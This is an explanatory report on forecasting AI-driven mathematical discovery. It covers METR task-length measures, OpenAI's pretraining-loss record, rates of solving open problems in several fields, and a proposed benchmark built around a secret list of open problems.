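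METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a person would need. The original version of this measure showed the length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on tasks where success depended on judgment. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

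METR's results are a stronger reason to expect more solved problems than to expect new theories, because models improve fastest on tasks that resemble proving a stated theorem and are weak on tasks that resemble choosing a good question or definition. But the results can't predict when a discovery will happen, because nobody can say how long a person would need for a problem that no person has solved. Even for solved problems, human time was a poor guide to how well models did in First Proof.

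The earliest sign of the discoveries to come may have been a change in several of these measures at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that task length, a mathematics index and a general index all began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared. These models, which write out long working before they answer, date from late 2024, well over a year before the unit distance result. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no such change. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

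### Pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *q* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log *q*, and the loss for the whole text is the average over all tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so log-perplexity and loss are the same number.

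Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss record on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence produced by training models to predict text. Cotra and Denain analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on unseen text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are calculated with natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token grew by 2% a year before February 2026 and has grown by 17% a year since.

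The change came one month before the first AI solution in Epoch AI's open-problem set and three months before the unit distance result. People inside OpenAI could have taken it as a warning, but outsiders didn't see the data until two days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

However, loss would have been misleading in earlier years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In the last of those years, the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 40%. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model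 for successful attempts. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on this later stage. A flat loss curve therefore would not have ruled out a rapid increase in discoveries.

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we would still have to work out which theorems the model could prove. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted on Don't Worry About the Vase, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

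The steep part of the curve may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the drop is a one-time catch-up, and extending the new slope into 2027 would be a mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of unseen text.

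The trend in general capability indices did not change when the trend in loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for this difference, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If the indices are right, the discoveries of 2026 came during a fairly steady rise in general ability. A steady rise could still produce a sudden wave of discoveries, for example if many open problems were of similar difficulty or if laboratories started trying thousands of them at once.

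### From crowded fields to sparse ones

Many of AI's successes in mathematics have been in combinatorics and number theory, which have large literatures, many clearly stated problems and good coverage in Mathlib. Whether those successes predict success in other fields depends on which of these advantages contributed to them.

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used long-running public records up to mid-August to look for a change in the pace of discovery. The records include lists of open problems compiled before AI could solve any of them, and the numbers are small.

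| List or record | Pace before 2026 | January to mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Green's 100 problems, mainly combinatorics and number theory | Just under two solutions a year | Three solved or partly solved, two of them with AI |
| The Open Problems Project, 78 problems in computational geometry | One solution each in 2015, 2019, 2023 and 2024 | No AI solutions |
| Smale's 18 problems, from many fields | Four solutions since 1998 | One, the Jacobian conjecture, with AI |
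| Fastest possible multiplication of large matrices | Six tiny improvements since 2010 | No improvement |

Green's list suggests an acceleration, but even at the old rate, about one such period in nine would have three or more solutions. The absence of new solutions on the computational geometry list is even less informative. At four solutions in ten years, we would expect only about a quarter of a solution in that time. Even if AI had made the field ten times as fast, the list could fairly easily have shown no new solutions.

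Computational geometry isn't obscure either, so a large literature can't be the whole explanation. METR suggests that fields may differ in how much people spend on AI attempts, how well the problems suit language models, how much laboratories disclose, and how good the records are. People have spent a lot of money on cybersecurity, where discoveries of software flaws have accelerated sharply.

A demonstration on a few problems can also be a poor guide to a whole field. In January, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new records on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model at trivial cost. Given these results, METR would have expected progress in optimisation to speed up significantly, but it found no clear acceleration in any of the seven records of algorithmic progress it examined.

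There is very little direct evidence for sparse fields. AlphaProof Nexus solved two of four open problems in algebraic geometry, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. First Proof's organisers found that systems did best on problems that resembled something in the literature, which is a reason to expect lower rates in fields with less literature. The October release is evidence against this, since Leech and colleagues say it covers most broad areas of mathematics. A success rate for each field among the 4,000 attempts would be much better evidence than a list of successes, because one model made all the attempts using roughly the same procedure.

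Extrapolating from successes alone can produce badly wrong predictions. METR quotes Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that about 99% of current open questions would have answers by the end of 2026. In October, OpenAI's model made no reported progress on more than 3,600 of the 4,000 problems it tried.

### A measure built for forecasting

Organisers could design a test to show whether its scores predict discoveries. They would collect 400 open problems, 100 from each of two fields with large literatures and two with small ones, and divide them at random into two lists of 200. They would publish list A and keep list B secret for a year, but release an encrypted copy of list B at the start so that nobody could change it later. Anyone might happen to work on a problem from list B, but no company could aim at the list without knowing which problems were on it.

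Each model would get one attempt at every problem on list A, with a limit of $300 per attempt at real prices, or at most $60,000 per model plus the cost of checking. The organisers would publish every attempt, including failures. They would accept Lean proofs where Mathlib has the necessary definitions and pay specialists to referee the rest, since requiring Lean would exclude many problems in the sparse fields. Before the test, they would mark any groups of problems that one idea might settle, and they would report the number of groups solved as well as the number of problems.

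Companies could enter unreleased models without revealing how good the models are before release. They would file encrypted scores on the day of the test and decrypt them when the model came out. Outsiders would then learn how far public scores had lagged behind those of unreleased models.

Forecasters would register a prediction of how many problems on list B people or AI systems would solve within the year, before anyone checked the results. They could base one prediction on Bloom's list. Astra solved two of his conjectures under test conditions, and about two months later the total solved by anyone was 17, or 8.5 times as many. If the best model solved six problems on list A, applying the same ratio would give a forecast of 51 solutions on list B. A second forecast, made without the test scores, would assume that each field continues at last year's pace. If the second forecast were closer,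 the test scores would have added nothing to the prediction.

A test of 200 problems can detect only large changes. If a model solved six of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The organisers would need about 190 problems to have a good chance of distinguishing a model that solves 3% from one that solves 10%, and about 750 to distinguish 3% from 6%. Testing one model on 750 problems would cost up to $225,000, about as much as Adamczewski and Bloom spent on their attempts with Astra.

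The count for list B would still depend on how hard people tried and whether they published their results. If a company ran 10,000 agents on one field, or stopped publishing, the count would change even if the models stayed the same. A single year also gives only one comparison between prediction and outcome. Starting a new pair of lists every three months would give four a year, if the organisers could find enough good problems and enough referees.
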